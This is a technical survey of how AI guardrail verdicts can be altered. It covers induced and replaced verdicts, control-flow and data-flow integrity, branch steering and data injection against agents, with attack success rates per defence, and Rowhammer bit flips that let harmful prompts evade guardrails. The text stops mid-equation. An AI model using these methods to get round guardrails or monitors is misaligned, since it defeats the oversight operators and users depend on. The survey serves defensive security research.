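# Integrity of allow-or-refuse decisions in AI guardrails

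## How a guardrail reaches a verdict, and where the verdict can be altered

An AI guardrail is a component, separate from the main model, that decides whether a request, a reply or an action may proceed. Companies put guardrails around chatbots, to screen what users type and what the model answers, and around agents, which are language models that call tools, read files and act on a user's behalf. The guardrail returns a verdict of allow or refuse, sometimes with a probability. Some guardrails can also escalate the case to a person or a stronger model. A few lines of ordinary code, called the enforcement point, read the verdict and either let the request, reply or action through or stop it. The enforcement point receives only this small value, even when the guardrail is a language model with billions of parameters.

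In computer security, data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorization. For a verdict, integrity must also cover what the guardrail computes it from, because an attacker can alter that instead of the verdict itself. Work on this problem is spread across hardware security, software security and language model research, and it has no settled name.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment, which shapes a model's general behaviour during training or prompting, from a guardrail, which inspects one action just before it runs. The simplest guardrails are hand-written rules over keywords, tool names and permissions, which are fast and predictable but ignore context. Classifiers such as Llama Guard score an input against a fixed list of harms. More recent designs use a language model that reads the agent's whole history, writes out an analysis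 and then gives its verdict. According to Zhou and colleagues, commercial coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code now use this kind of guardrail to approve actions automatically.

Some toolkits combine several detectors. LlamaFirewall, one of the systems that *guardscope* (2026) lists, detects jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety constraints), checks the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and scans the code the agent writes. Guardrails also differ in where they are placed. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes input guardrails, which check what enters an agent, from output guardrails, which check its replies and tool calls. Output guardrails can therefore catch an attack whose text looked harmless when it entered.

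### One request, from text to action

The following case and its numbers are illustrative. An office agent has just read a supplier's web page and now proposes to email a spreadsheet of customer records to an address outside the company.

The program around the guardrail first assembles an input containing the proposed email, the recent session history (including the web page), the company's policy on customer data, and the question of whether sending the email is harmful under that policy. The guardrail model runs on this input and returns a score of 0.91 for "harmful". Code then compares the score with the threshold the company has set, 0.5. Because the score is higher, the verdict is refuse. The program passes the verdict to the enforcement point, within the same process or across a network. The enforcement point executes an instruction of the form "if the verdict is allow, send; otherwise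 stop", so the email is not sent.

Let *s*(*x*) be the score for an input *x*, and let τ be the threshold. The verdict *d*(*x*) is "refuse" when *s*(*x*) ≥ τ and "allow" otherwise.

The verdict depends heavily on the threshold τ. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial decision model on 116 messages, some of them prompt injections, meaning text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. A randomly chosen injection scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless message about 98% of the time, yet at a fixed threshold of 0.5 the model caught only half of the injections, with no false alarms. On a set of unfair clauses from terms of service, choosing new thresholds on separate examples raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.50 to 0.75 without changing the model. This sensitivity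 can also be misused, since anyone who can move τ to 0.95 in the illustration can get the email sent.

### Errors in two directions

A fail-open error allows what the policy prohibits, and the harm goes ahead. A fail-closed error refuses what the policy permits, and usually somebody loses time. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, measure the two separately. Write *y*(*x*) for the verdict that the policy requires on input *x*, and *d*(*x*) for the verdict that the guardrail returns. The rates are then

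$$
\mathrm{FO} = \frac{|\{x : y(x)=\text{refuse},\ d(x)=\text{allow}\}|}{|\{x : y(x)=\text{refuse}\}|}
\qquad
\mathrm{FC} = \frac{|\{x : y(x)=\text{allow},\ d(x)=\text{refuse}\}|}{|\{x : y(x)=\text{allow}\}|}
$$

The fail-open rate is the share of prohibited requests that a guardrail allows, and the fail-closed rate is the share of permitted requests that it refuses. Accuracy combines both kinds of request, so it can be high even when a guardrail is useless. If 100 of 1,000 requests are prohibited, a guardrail that allows everything has an accuracy of 90% and a fail-open rate of 100%. A low fail-open or fail-closed rate can also mislead on its own. Azizi and colleagues tested a small general-purpose language model on 300 messages, half of them prompt injections. The model had a fail-open rate of 0.7%, but it also refused every harmless message.

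To score an attack, they count only the prohibited requests that the guardrail refused before the attack, since an attacker gains nothing by reversing a decision that was already wrong. If *B* is that set and *x*′ is the attacked version of *x*, the success rate is

$$
\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{open}} = \frac{|\{x \in B : d(x')=\text{allow}\}|}{|B|}
\qquad
B = \{x : y(x)=\text{refuse},\ d(x)=\text{refuse}\}
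$$

A guardrail that seldom refuses has a small *B*, so its success rate is based on few cases and needs to be reported alongside the plain fail-open rate.

Sometimes a guardrail doesn't reach a verdict. Zhou and colleagues planted text in web pages and files that made guardrails reason at 13 to 63 times their normal length. An operator can cap the reasoning, but when a case hits the cap, the enforcement point must act on a preset default instead of a verdict the guardrail computed. An attacker who can exhaust the budget can then get the action through if the default is allow, or shut out legitimate users if it is refuse.

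### Typed decision models

Some recent guardrails produce no text. A typed decision model returns only a probability, a choice among named options or a score. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, define the class by its interface. The caller supplies a state, which is the text or data to judge, and one or more questions. Each question has an instruction and a closed set of options, which may include short written definitions. For each question, the model returns a probability distribution over exactly those options. The caller can declare new options with every request, whereas a conventional classifier has fixed labels. The model answers each question without access to its answers to the others.

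Jev, the model in the threshold tests above, was the first commercial model with this interface. The company TypeSafe released it in mid-September 2026. In an example from *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), the state is a customer's complaint that an app crashes on startup, the question is which team should handle it, and the options are billing, technical and delivery. Jev returns technical, with probabilities of 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02 for the three options in that order. For a yes-or-no question, Jev returns only the probability of yes, and the application applies a threshold to it, as in the email case.

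TypeSafe's launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), lists guardrails and jailbreak detection among the intended uses and gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Competitors followed quickly. OpenAI made its Decisions API, which also offers three forms of answer, generally available on 22 October, according to Mynavi News (*OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化*, 2026). Perplexity and Cloudflare offer decision models too. Tang and Zheng trace most of the ingredients to older work, such as models that rank search results by the probability of a "yes", and find no sign so far that typed output by itself makes a model more accurate.

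Almeida also writes that Jev never makes type errors. This means that if the options are allow and refuse, the program will receive one of the two and never a sentence it cannot parse. The guarantee does not cover whether the answer is correct, so a wrong "allow" would still meet it.

### Five places where a change can enter

In the illustration, a sound guardrail refuses the email at 0.91. The table lists five changes, again with invented numbers, that would each get the email sent.

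| Place | What changes | What follows | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text judged | The web page contains a line that looks like a prior approval | The score falls to 0.38 | Induced |
| The question or policy | The policy text loses its clause on outside addresses | The score falls to 0.22 | Induced |
| The model's memory | A fault alters a stored parameter of the guardrail | The score falls to 0.12 | Induced |
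| The verdict itself | Something overwrites "refuse" with "allow" | The score is still 0.91 | Replaced |
| The verdict's later use | The program takes the "allow" from an earlier, harmless email | The score is still 0.91 | Replaced |

An induced verdict is a wrong verdict that the guardrail computes itself because something it reads or runs on has changed. A replaced verdict is one that somebody changed or swapped for another after the guardrail computed it. Rowhammer, a hardware attack that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, can produce either kind. A flipped bit in the guardrail's parameters may induce a wrong verdict, while one in the memory cell that stores the finished verdict replaces it. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer against a guardrail as one step of a longer attack that got a jailbreak prompt to the main model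 unaltered.

The distinction determines which checks can work. Suppose the guardrail digitally signs each verdict. If someone overwrites the verdict afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the enforcement point can reject it. If the program picks up an older verdict, the signature still matches unless it also covers the exact request, policy and record version that the verdict was made for. Tying these together is called binding. A signature does nothing against an induced verdict, because the guardrail did compute "allow" and the signature is genuine.

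Running the guardrail a second time, on an intact machine with the same inputs, should expose a fault in the first machine's memory or an overwritten verdict. The second run will probably repeat the mistake if a misleading web page caused it, because the page is still among the inputs. A rule that treats every disagreement between the two runs as an attack will also raise some false alarms. Tang and Zheng cite a test in which Jev changed 4 of 510 labels when it received identical requests twice.

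The natural way to detect a changed question or policy is to compare what the guardrail received with a protected original. *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that such a check must catch, in which an altered component asks the model whether permission should be *withheld* while the downstream code still treats yes as approval. When the model answers this question correctly, the application does the opposite of what the policy requires. A check that only looks for the policy's terms in the question would miss this change.

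The text being judged is a difficult case because there may be no original to compare it with. A misleading web page, for example, can lead to a wrong verdict even though nobody altered it in transit, because the guardrail misjudged the real page.

### Control-flow integrity and the legal branch

Control-flow integrity is an established defence for ordinary programs. A running program often reads the address of the next piece of code from memory, so an attacker who can write to that memory can make the program jump anywhere. *SACK*, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, describes how the defence prevents this. An analysis determines in advance which destinations are legitimate for each such jump, and a run-time check stops the program if a jump's destination is not among them.

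The check cannot detect a changed verdict. The enforcement point must be able to take both the "allow" branch, which is right for most requests, and the "refuse" branch, so both are in the permitted set. Suppose the guardrail rightly allows a harmless email and wrongly allows one containing customer records. In both cases, the enforcement point reads the value "allow" and jumps to the code that sends mail. A monitor that checks only the sequence of jumps cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must either pass both emails or stop both, and stopping both would break the product.

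A more precise control-flow integrity policy does not help. Zhang and colleagues call a policy perfectly precise if it permits only destinations that some benign input reaches. Benign inputs reach "allow", so even a perfectly precise policy must permit it or break legitimate behaviour. Usually the policy doesn't even apply to the verdict, because an if-statement has both of its destinations fixed in the program code and control-flow integrity checks only jumps whose destinations come from memory. Checking control flow inside the guardrail would also reveal little, because altering a neural network's parameters changes the numbers it computes but leaves the code it runs much the same.

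Control-flow integrity still makes it harder for an attacker to jump past the call to the guardrail. But an attacker who can change the verdict does not need to bypass the call, and attacks on conventional programs exploited the same gap well before guardrails existed.

Control-flow integrity has the same gap in agents as in programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's control flow as the sequence and selection of its tool calls. An agent has control-flow integrity if it keeps to a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data then cannot add a step to the plan, but it can influence the values that select among the plan's existing branches, and a verdict is such a value.

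Data-flow integrity protects the verdict value itself by restricting which sources may write or influence a given piece of data. In its simpler form, it would let only the guardrail's own output code write the verdict, so an overwrite from anywhere else would fail. A stronger form also tracks influence. The system records which sources each value depends on and checks a policy before the value reaches a tool. The agent design that Peters-Gill and colleagues study does this with the data in tool calls.

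The stronger form is difficult to apply to guardrails because a guardrail exists to read untrusted text, so all its verdicts depend on that text. A rule that rejected every verdict influenced by untrusted text would reject everything the guardrail produces, and exempting the guardrail would let the misleading web page influence the verdict again. The defence can protect the question, the policy and the finished verdict from outside influence, but it cannot determine whether the text influenced the verdict for a good reason or a bad one.

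### Four attackers, by what they control

The least privileged attacker controls only text. This may be a user typing into a chat window, or someone who writes a web page, document or tool reply that an agent will later read. Banerjee and colleagues call this the remote attacker and assume it does not know how the system fits together. Azizi and colleagues let it control one marked span of the text being judged. They separately consider an attacker who can influence the names of the options, which is possible when a program builds its questions from a configuration file or a tool-supplied schema. An attacker who controls only text normally produces induced verdicts.

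An attacker who controls a software component next to the decision model can also alter the verdict. In the model of Dong and colleagues, one component extracts facts from a source, another writes the question, the decision model answers, a further component interprets the answer, and fixed code decides. The attacker controls one of the three components around the decision model, which is not itself compromised. Depending on the component, the attacker can induce a wrong verdict by altering the facts or the question, or replace the verdict with an authentic answer to an earlier request. The study assumes the attacker already controls the component and does not show how anyone would gain that control, so it is evidence about the consequences of such an attack, not its likelihood.

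An attacker with access to memory or hardware can reach both the guardrail's parameters and the stored verdict, through either software flaws or hardware faults. Zhang and colleagues assume a bug that lets the attacker read and write a program's memory freely, an assumption that is standard in their field but generous to the attacker. Rowhammer, a hardware attack, gives far less control but needs no bug in the program. An attacker can also move from one level of access to another. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a remote attacker may gain privileges through crafted queries, and that a privileged attacker who reaches performance counters or precise timers can begin to mount hardware attacks.

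The last attacker is the operator. A company may advertise a guardrail and run a weaker one, or none, and its users see only the replies. The operator controls all five places and the signing key, so a signature the operator could have produced alone proves nothing to an outsider. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) therefore moves the guardrail into protected hardware and uses attestation, a signed statement from that hardware of which code ran and on what data. Users can then verify that the guardrail ran, while the developer keeps the agent private.

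## Programs and agents that follow permitted paths on altered data

A running program keeps two kinds of data in memory. Control data, such as function pointers and return addresses, determines which code runs next. Everything else is non-control data, such as user names, file paths, counters and the flag that records whether a user has logged in. Early attackers mostly overwrote control data, and defenders designed many protections, including control-flow integrity, to stop that.

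In 2005, Chen, Xu and colleagues, in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, disputed the common belief that attacks on non-control data were rare in real software. They built such attacks against FTP, SSH, Telnet and HTTP servers and compromised the security of each. A simplified example is a login flag that a server sets to 1 after accepting a password and reads before opening a session. An attacker who can write to the server's memory sets the flag to 1 without supplying a password, and the server opens the session with the same code it runs for a legitimate user. Chen and colleagues expected attackers to adopt such methods once control-flow protection blocked the usual ones.

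*Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) describes these attacks as Turing-complete, meaning that altered data alone can in principle make a vulnerable program carry out any computation. Attackers do this through data-oriented programming, repeatedly altering data so that harmless operations already in the program combine into a harmful sequence. Overwriting a verdict is far simpler because it takes one change to one value. Chong still finds the threat inadequately addressed two decades after the attacks on servers.

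### Checking which instruction wrote a value

Castro, Costa and Harris (2006) observed in *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* that software attacks often write data to unintended places. Their defence analyses the program to work out how data should move through it, then adds checks that stop any other movement at run time.

Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Runtime Memory Safety* (2010) set out the mechanism. For every instruction *r* that reads a value, the analysis lists the instructions that may legitimately have written it. Call this set *W*(*r*). While the program runs, the added code keeps a table of the last instruction *L*(*a*) that wrote to each memory address *a*. Before *r* reads from *a*, the code checks that

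$$
L(a) \in W(r)
$$

In the login example, *W*(*r*) contains only the instructions in the login routine that set the flag. If an attacker exploits a bug in another routine to overwrite the flag, the table lists that routine's instruction as the last writer. That instruction is not in *W*(*r*), so the check fails. The same check would catch many replaced verdicts.

The check would miss other cases. A Rowhammer fault changes a bit without executing any write instruction at that address, so the table still shows the legitimate writer. The check also passes when the legitimate writer stores a wrong value. If something misleads the login routine into accepting a bad password, the routine itself sets the flag incorrectly, and the check finds no violation. It would pass an induced verdict for the same reason.

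### Approved functions in the wrong place

Even attacks on control data can comply with a precise control-flow policy. Large programs often use a pointer in memory to select one of several approved functions. Zhang and colleagues, who presented SACK at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, replaced one approved function with another that the same call is allowed to reach.

The leading example is an authorization check in the database engine SQLite. In its safe mode, SQLite calls a function that compares each command with a list of prohibited ones. The same call can also reach a function that only checks for enough memory to build an index. If an attacker substitutes the second function for the first, SQLite still makes the call before each command, but the second function does not examine the command and will probably return approval. Benign runs use both functions, so even a perfectly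 precise policy has to permit both.

Zhang and colleagues tested 22 security features in seven widely used programs, including the web servers Nginx and Apache, the administrator tool Sudo and the JavaScript engine V8. For each feature they prepared an input that should trigger it and a description of the expected behaviour, such as rejecting a request without a password. They counted a substitution as an attack only if the feature failed and every later call stayed within the destinations seen in benign runs. Of 267,141 substitutions, 713 broke the expected behaviour. They removed those that led to unseen destinations, merged repeats and checked the rest by hand, which left 419 attacks.

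Eighteen of the 22 features failed in at least one attack. They included four of six authentication features, both rate limits on requests or logins, all three audit logs, and eight of nine features that block dangerous operations. Nginx's encryption was among the four that did not fail in any attack.

Of the 41 attacks on Nginx's password protection, five made the server skip authentication, and one replaced the password check with a weaker one based on network addresses. The other 35 interfered with the code that reads the configuration file, so the server never loaded its access rules properly. For a guardrail, the closest equivalent would be a policy text that lost a clause before the guardrail read it.

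The total of 419 is better evidence of how many openings exist than of how easily an attacker could reach them. The researchers altered the pointers with code they had added to the programs, to simulate the memory bug they assume. They also built five complete attacks from real bugs in SQLite, V8 and Nginx, but all of those bugs were patched years ago. They probably missed many attacks, because their inputs exercised only 13.7% of the programs' pointer-based calls on average.

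Zhang and colleagues distinguish SACK from data-only attacks because it alters function pointers, which are control data. The strictest form of control-flow integrity, which determines at runtime the single correct destination for each pointer-based jump, would block all 419 attacks. It would not protect a stored verdict, which involves no such jump.

### What a record of the path can reveal

In control-flow attestation, a device records the path a program took and sends a signed record to a remote verifier, which checks whether the run was legitimate. The most detailed schemes record every control-flow transfer in the run, according to *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024).

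*C-FLAT* (2016), an early scheme for small embedded devices, covers attacks that control-flow integrity misses, in which a corrupted variable sends the program down a different path. It excludes attacks that leave the path unchanged, such as redirecting a data pointer so that the program sends out a private key instead of the intended data. *LO-FAT* (2017) moves the recording of the program's path into hardware and also addresses corrupted loop counters.

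Replacing a "refuse" verdict with "allow" changes the program's path, and the record would accurately show that the program took the "allow" branch. But the verifier can tell that this branch is wrong only if it knows which verdict the request should have received, and a verifier that knew this could do the guardrail's job itself.

Chilese, Mitev and colleagues (2024), in *One for All and All for One*, tried to do without a list of correct paths. Their system, RAGE, learns what a normal run looks like and flags runs that differ too much from it. A tracer in protected hardware records the address of each block of code as it executes. The verifier turns this trace into a graph whose nodes are the blocks and whose edges are the jumps between them. Each node also has statistics, such as how often the program visited the block and when it first and last did so. A small neural network, trained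 on the graph of a single benign run, maps each node to a point in space. RAGE then measures how far the points of a new run lie from those of the benign run.

To set the alarm threshold, RAGE takes ten other benign runs and computes their distances *d* from the training run:

$$
t = \operatorname{mean}(d) + 2\operatorname{std}(d)
$$

Any run with a distance above *t* counts as an attack.

Chilese and colleagues tested this on synthetic traces of two kinds of attack. In return-oriented programming, the attacker corrupts return addresses to chain together fragments of existing code, which adds new edges to the graph. To simulate data-oriented programming, the researchers inserted about 2,000 extra steps, all of them jumps the program had already taken. On 18 benchmark programs for embedded devices, RAGE had an average F1 score of 98.0% for the return-oriented attacks and 91.0% for the data-oriented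 ones, with false alarms on 3.2% of benign runs. On cryptographic software, the averages were 97.5% and 84.4%, with false alarms on 5.5% of benign runs.

The averages include some weak results on data-oriented attacks. In a benchmark program that counts prime numbers, RAGE caught 53% of the attacks. In a key-exchange program, it caught 86%, but more than a third of its alarms were false.

These attacks are harder to detect because they leave the shape of the graph unchanged. According to Chilese and colleagues, they show up only in the node statistics, typically because the program visits some blocks unusually often. In the key-exchange program, a normal run has about 223,000 steps, and the attack adds roughly 1%.

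Changing a single permission value causes no such disturbance. If an attacker overwrites "refuse" with "allow" for the email with customer records, the program visits the same blocks in the same order as for a harmless email, so its visit counts stay within the normal range. RAGE cannot distinguish the two runs because its tracer records addresses but omits the data, to avoid leaking information to the verifier. Chilese and colleagues did not test a change this small, so this conclusion is based on the features they describe.

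Some attestation schemes add a program's inputs and outputs to the signed report. A verifier could then check the verdict against the request, but only by judging the request again.

### Steering an agent between approved branches

AI agents have the same gap, even when a dual-LLM design protects their plan. In this design, a planner model reads only the user's request and other trusted information, and writes the plan. A second, quarantined model reads web pages, emails and files, but cannot call tools or change the plan.

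For some tasks the plan can be a fixed sequence of steps, but not for computer-use agents, which operate websites by mouse and keyboard. The planner cannot know in advance what a page will show, so its plan has to include branches for the different possibilities. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual meaning of control-flow integrity for agents, that every action must belong to the authorized plan. It adds data-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted data neither influence which authorized branch the agent takes nor dictate the security-critical parameters of its actions.

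Branch steering violates only data-flow integrity. Suppose an agent's plan is to buy an item if the displayed price is at most $50 and otherwise stop, and a seller plants a false price of $40 in a product review. If the quarantined model returns $40, the agent buys the item. The planted text contains no instruction, and the plan allowed the purchase.

This definition requires much more than the defence for conventional programs, in which Castro and colleagues check which instruction wrote a value. In the shopping example, their check would pass because the quarantined model is the approved writer of the price. The agent version also covers whatever the writer read, which here includes the seller's review.

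Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to measure the problem. It has 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers and changes to drug doses. On the cases that ordinary agents can run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and only slightly less often, 89.5%, against a dual-LLM agent, which separates the planner from untrusted text.

The researchers' own design, COBRA, limits which sites each branch may contact, which operations it may request and which values it may send. It sets these limits before the agent reads anything untrusted. Fixed code then checks each outgoing web request and tool call against the current branch's limits, and permissions lapse when the agent leaves that branch. None of the 199 attack cases succeeded against the full system. When the researchers switched off the component that each group of cases targeted, 87.6% succeeded.

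The 0% figure covers less than the definition of data-flow integrity does. COBRA lets a value supplied by an attacker select a branch if the value satisfies the plan's limits. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment, so steering an agent into the wrong branch would not count if every action there is within limits. A false "allow" from a guardrail could steer an agent in this way. If the plan permits the agent to email the spreadsheet to the outside address once it has an "allow", the email passes every check.

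Zingrillo and colleagues discuss a related weakness. If a checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA must read the total from the screen, where the quarantined model may confuse the shop's price with a similar-looking price in an advertisement or review. Checking the outgoing request cannot correct this mistake, because the request does not include the price.

COBRA's protection also depends on how precisely it can describe permitted operations. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks through web pages, 14 of 19 attacks that made unauthorized requests succeeded when COBRA had only a list of permitted sites. With an approved description of each site's operations, it blocked all 19, but few websites publish such descriptions. Two further attacks sent a permitted request containing objectionable free text, which fixed code cannot evaluate.

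COBRA's effect on usefulness varies. On STEER-Bench, it kept 97% of the dual-LLM agent's performance on tasks without an attack. On 361 general computer tasks, an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet-5 completed 184 without COBRA and 140 with it. A planner that writes its whole plan in advance often fails to anticipate what the screen will show.

### False data in trusted fields

An attacker can also make false data look as if it came from a reliable source. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when an agent's data mixes trusted and untrusted parts. In an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, which an agent may use to decide whether to act on the message, but the sender controls the body. In agent data injection, the attacker writes text in an untrusted part so that the language model mistakes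 it for a trusted part. For example, a passage in the body of one email can look like a separate email from a colleague.

Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, and let *M* be the model's output. The attacker always adds *A* to *U*. In the better-known instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if *A* were part of its instructions. In data injection, it behaves almost as if *A* were trusted data:

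$$
M(I,\,T,\,U+A) \approx M(I+A,\,T,\,U) \quad \text{(instruction injection)}
$$

$$
M(I,\,T,\,U+A) \approx M(I,\,T+A,\,U) \quad \text{(data injection)}
$$

The agent keeps working on the user's task, but with false facts. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on commercial products. Three browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, clicked a button of the attacker's choice, such as "Buy Now", while summarizing product reviews. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran a stranger's command because it appeared to come from a project's maintainer. They also merged a malicious code change after reading a fabricated record of its contents. In the merge case, the agent did decide whether the code was safe, but it based that decision on harmless code the attacker had invented. The agents asked for the user's approval before running a command or merging, but the reasons they displayed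 were based on the same false data.

To compare defences, the researchers used AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, banking, travel and office tools. They added 108 data injection attacks to 96 ordinary tasks and ran every agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. They also ran 935 existing instruction injection attacks, which succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any setting, even without an added defence. Data injection gave very different results:

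| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then executes the steps separately | 40.7% |
| Randomization | Adds unpredictable tags to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
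| CaMeL without policies | Separates the planner from a quarantined model | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Also tracks where data came from and checks policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks implicit flows | 0% |

The two guardrails in the table gave almost no protection. Prompt Guard flagged none of the 108 data injection attacks, although it caught about a third of the instruction injections. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the data injection attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but it gave the right reason for only one referral. It checks whether an action fits the user's request, and the actions that result from data injection usually do.

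In CaMeL, the dual-LLM design that Peters-Gill and colleagues study, the planner writes the plan as a Python program. The layer that executes the program tracks sources and checks policies. Without policies, the quarantined model still extracted false values, and the program used them in approved steps. Normal mode should have stopped more of this, but Choi and colleagues found a bug in it. Values that the quarantined model extracted from a tool's reply lost their "untrusted" label and passed the policy check. The drop from 23.1% to 0% therefore does not measure only the benefit of tracking implicit flows.

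### What strict mode tracks, and its cost

An untrusted value can affect a program's result through an explicit flow, where the program copies the value or computes something from it, or through an implicit flow, where the value decides which branch runs. For example, a program might set "approved" to "no" and then change it to "yes" if an email mentions a manager's consent. The word "yes" comes from the planner's own code, so a system that tracks only explicit flows treats it as trusted, even though whoever wrote the email determined the result.

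Tracking implicit flows closes this gap by also counting the condition as a source. In general terms, the label of a value *v* becomes

$$
\text{label}(v) = \bigcup_{u \in \text{inputs}(v)} \text{label}(u) \;\cup \bigcup_{c \in \text{conditions}(v)} \text{label}(c)
$$

where inputs(*v*) are the values from which the program computed *v*, and conditions(*v*) are the tests that decided whether the assignment ran. In the example, "approved" now carries the email's "untrusted" label, and a policy can refuse to let it authorize a payment. A verdict of allow or refuse affects the program through exactly this kind of flow, because the program uses the verdict to choose a branch.

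With no attack present, the undefended agent completed 83 of 96 ordinary tasks (86.5%), while the agent in strict mode completed 35 (36.5%). Many ordinary tasks require an agent to read something and act on it, and strict tracking applies the "untrusted" label to whatever depends on that reading.

Defences that preserved more usefulness stopped fewer attacks. Usefulness was 83.3% with randomization and 81.4% with Progent, but roughly a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Choi and colleagues also caution that complete policies are much harder to write for real deployments than for a benchmark.

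Labels protect an agent only while they stay attached to the data, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show how data can lose its labels when it passes between agents. They connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate the work, one to read a database and one to send messages. None had policies beyond the fixed plan. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating and database agents handled the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then included it in a request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats every incoming request as a trusted instruction from its user. The messaging agent added the email to its plan and sent it, even though all three agents had kept to their own plans.

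Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this leak between agents with a protocol that passes instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the new protocol. Attacks can therefore exploit the leak, but those in this benchmark seldom did.

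## Memory faults in a guardrail

In the attacks described so far, a program wrote a false value or a model misread a text. Data in memory can also change without any program writing to it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge. A bit flip is an unintended change of a bit from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0.

Some bit flips are accidental. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) lists cosmic radiation, electromagnetic interference and temperature changes among the causes. It adds that a language model's large number of parameters makes a flip somewhere among them more likely.

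Attackers can use Rowhammer to flip bits deliberately. The charge in a memory cell leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row of cells at a fixed interval, which is 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards. Each access to a row also disturbs the rows next to it. If a program accesses one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that it reads as the opposite value. The program does not need write access to the neighbouring row, which may hold another customer's data.

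Researchers first demonstrated Rowhammer on graphics cards, where most language models run, in 2025. Their attack produced about 16 bit flips per gigabyte on an NVIDIA A6000. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction switched off. The highest of these rates is about two-thirds of the 550,000 per gigabyte that attacks on ordinary computer memory have reached.

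The damage depends on which bit flips. A signed 8-bit integer stores the number 5 as 00000101. Flipping the last bit gives 4, while flipping the first gives −123. Many language models use a 16-bit format called BF16, which has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Flipping the top bit of the fraction changes the number by a quarter to a half of its value, and flipping the top bit of the exponent can multiply it by 2¹²⁸.

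### Four targets in one guardrail

A bit flip could alter a guardrail's decision by changing any of four kinds of data in memory. The first three can lead the guardrail to a wrong verdict if corrupted. Its stored weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay in memory as long as it runs, so a flip there can affect every request until somebody reloads the model. Its copy of the request stays in memory only while the guardrail judges it. Its cached intermediate state holds the results of processing text that many requests share, such as the policy, so a flip there affects every request that reuses those results. The fourth is the finished verdict, which is the smallest target. A flip there replaces the verdict directly and affects one action.

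Faults in weights have received the most research. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, review experiments in which one bit flip crippled a 14-billion-parameter model and fewer than 25 removed a model's safety training. Their own attack uses fewer than 50 flips to make a model give a chosen false answer to selected questions, and it leaves most other answers intact. A guardrail altered in this way might allow one kind of prohibited request and still pass routine tests. But these experiments used general-purpose language models, and Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every weight and can flip chosen bits.

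Hitting a selected bit in real hardware is much harder. In *RegionAlign*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) aimed electromagnetic pulses at a small NVIDIA computer and corrupted model weights in its memory, but none of their 2,500 attempts reached the block of weights they had chosen beforehand. Rowhammer gives an attacker more control over location, but it can flip only weak memory cells, and often in only one direction.

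### Cascade: two copies of one request

In the *Cascade* study of March 2026, Banerjee and colleagues target the guardrail's copy of the user's request. In the system they attack, the guardrail and the main model run as separate services, each with its own copy. A language model receives text as a list of numbers, one for each word or part of a word, so flipping a bit in one of those numbers replaces a word with an unrelated one.

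Suppose the flip removes the one word that makes a request recognizably harmful. The guardrail reads a harmless or meaningless sentence and returns "allow". The main model's copy is intact, so the main model receives the original request. If *x*₁ is the guardrail's copy and *x*₂ the main model's, the program computes *d*(*x*₁) and then acts on *x*₂. The verdict is relevant to the action only as long as

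$$
x_1 = x_2
$$

and nothing in the system checks this.

Banerjee and colleagues tried the fault on 50 malicious prompts and report that 82% evaded the guardrail. Two variants left the words unchanged but altered the data that determines how much attention each word gets. Their evasion rates were 72% and 94%. Changing a single word worked less well on prompts with several suspicious words.

The faults were almost certainly simulated. For this step, the study cites PyTorchFI, a software tool that alters values inside a running model, and it describes no memory module or physical flip. It takes the probability that a flip succeeds from two other papers. The success rate for the whole attack is then a product of the chance of a flip, the evasion rate and the rate at which the main model answers once the prompt reaches it:

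$$
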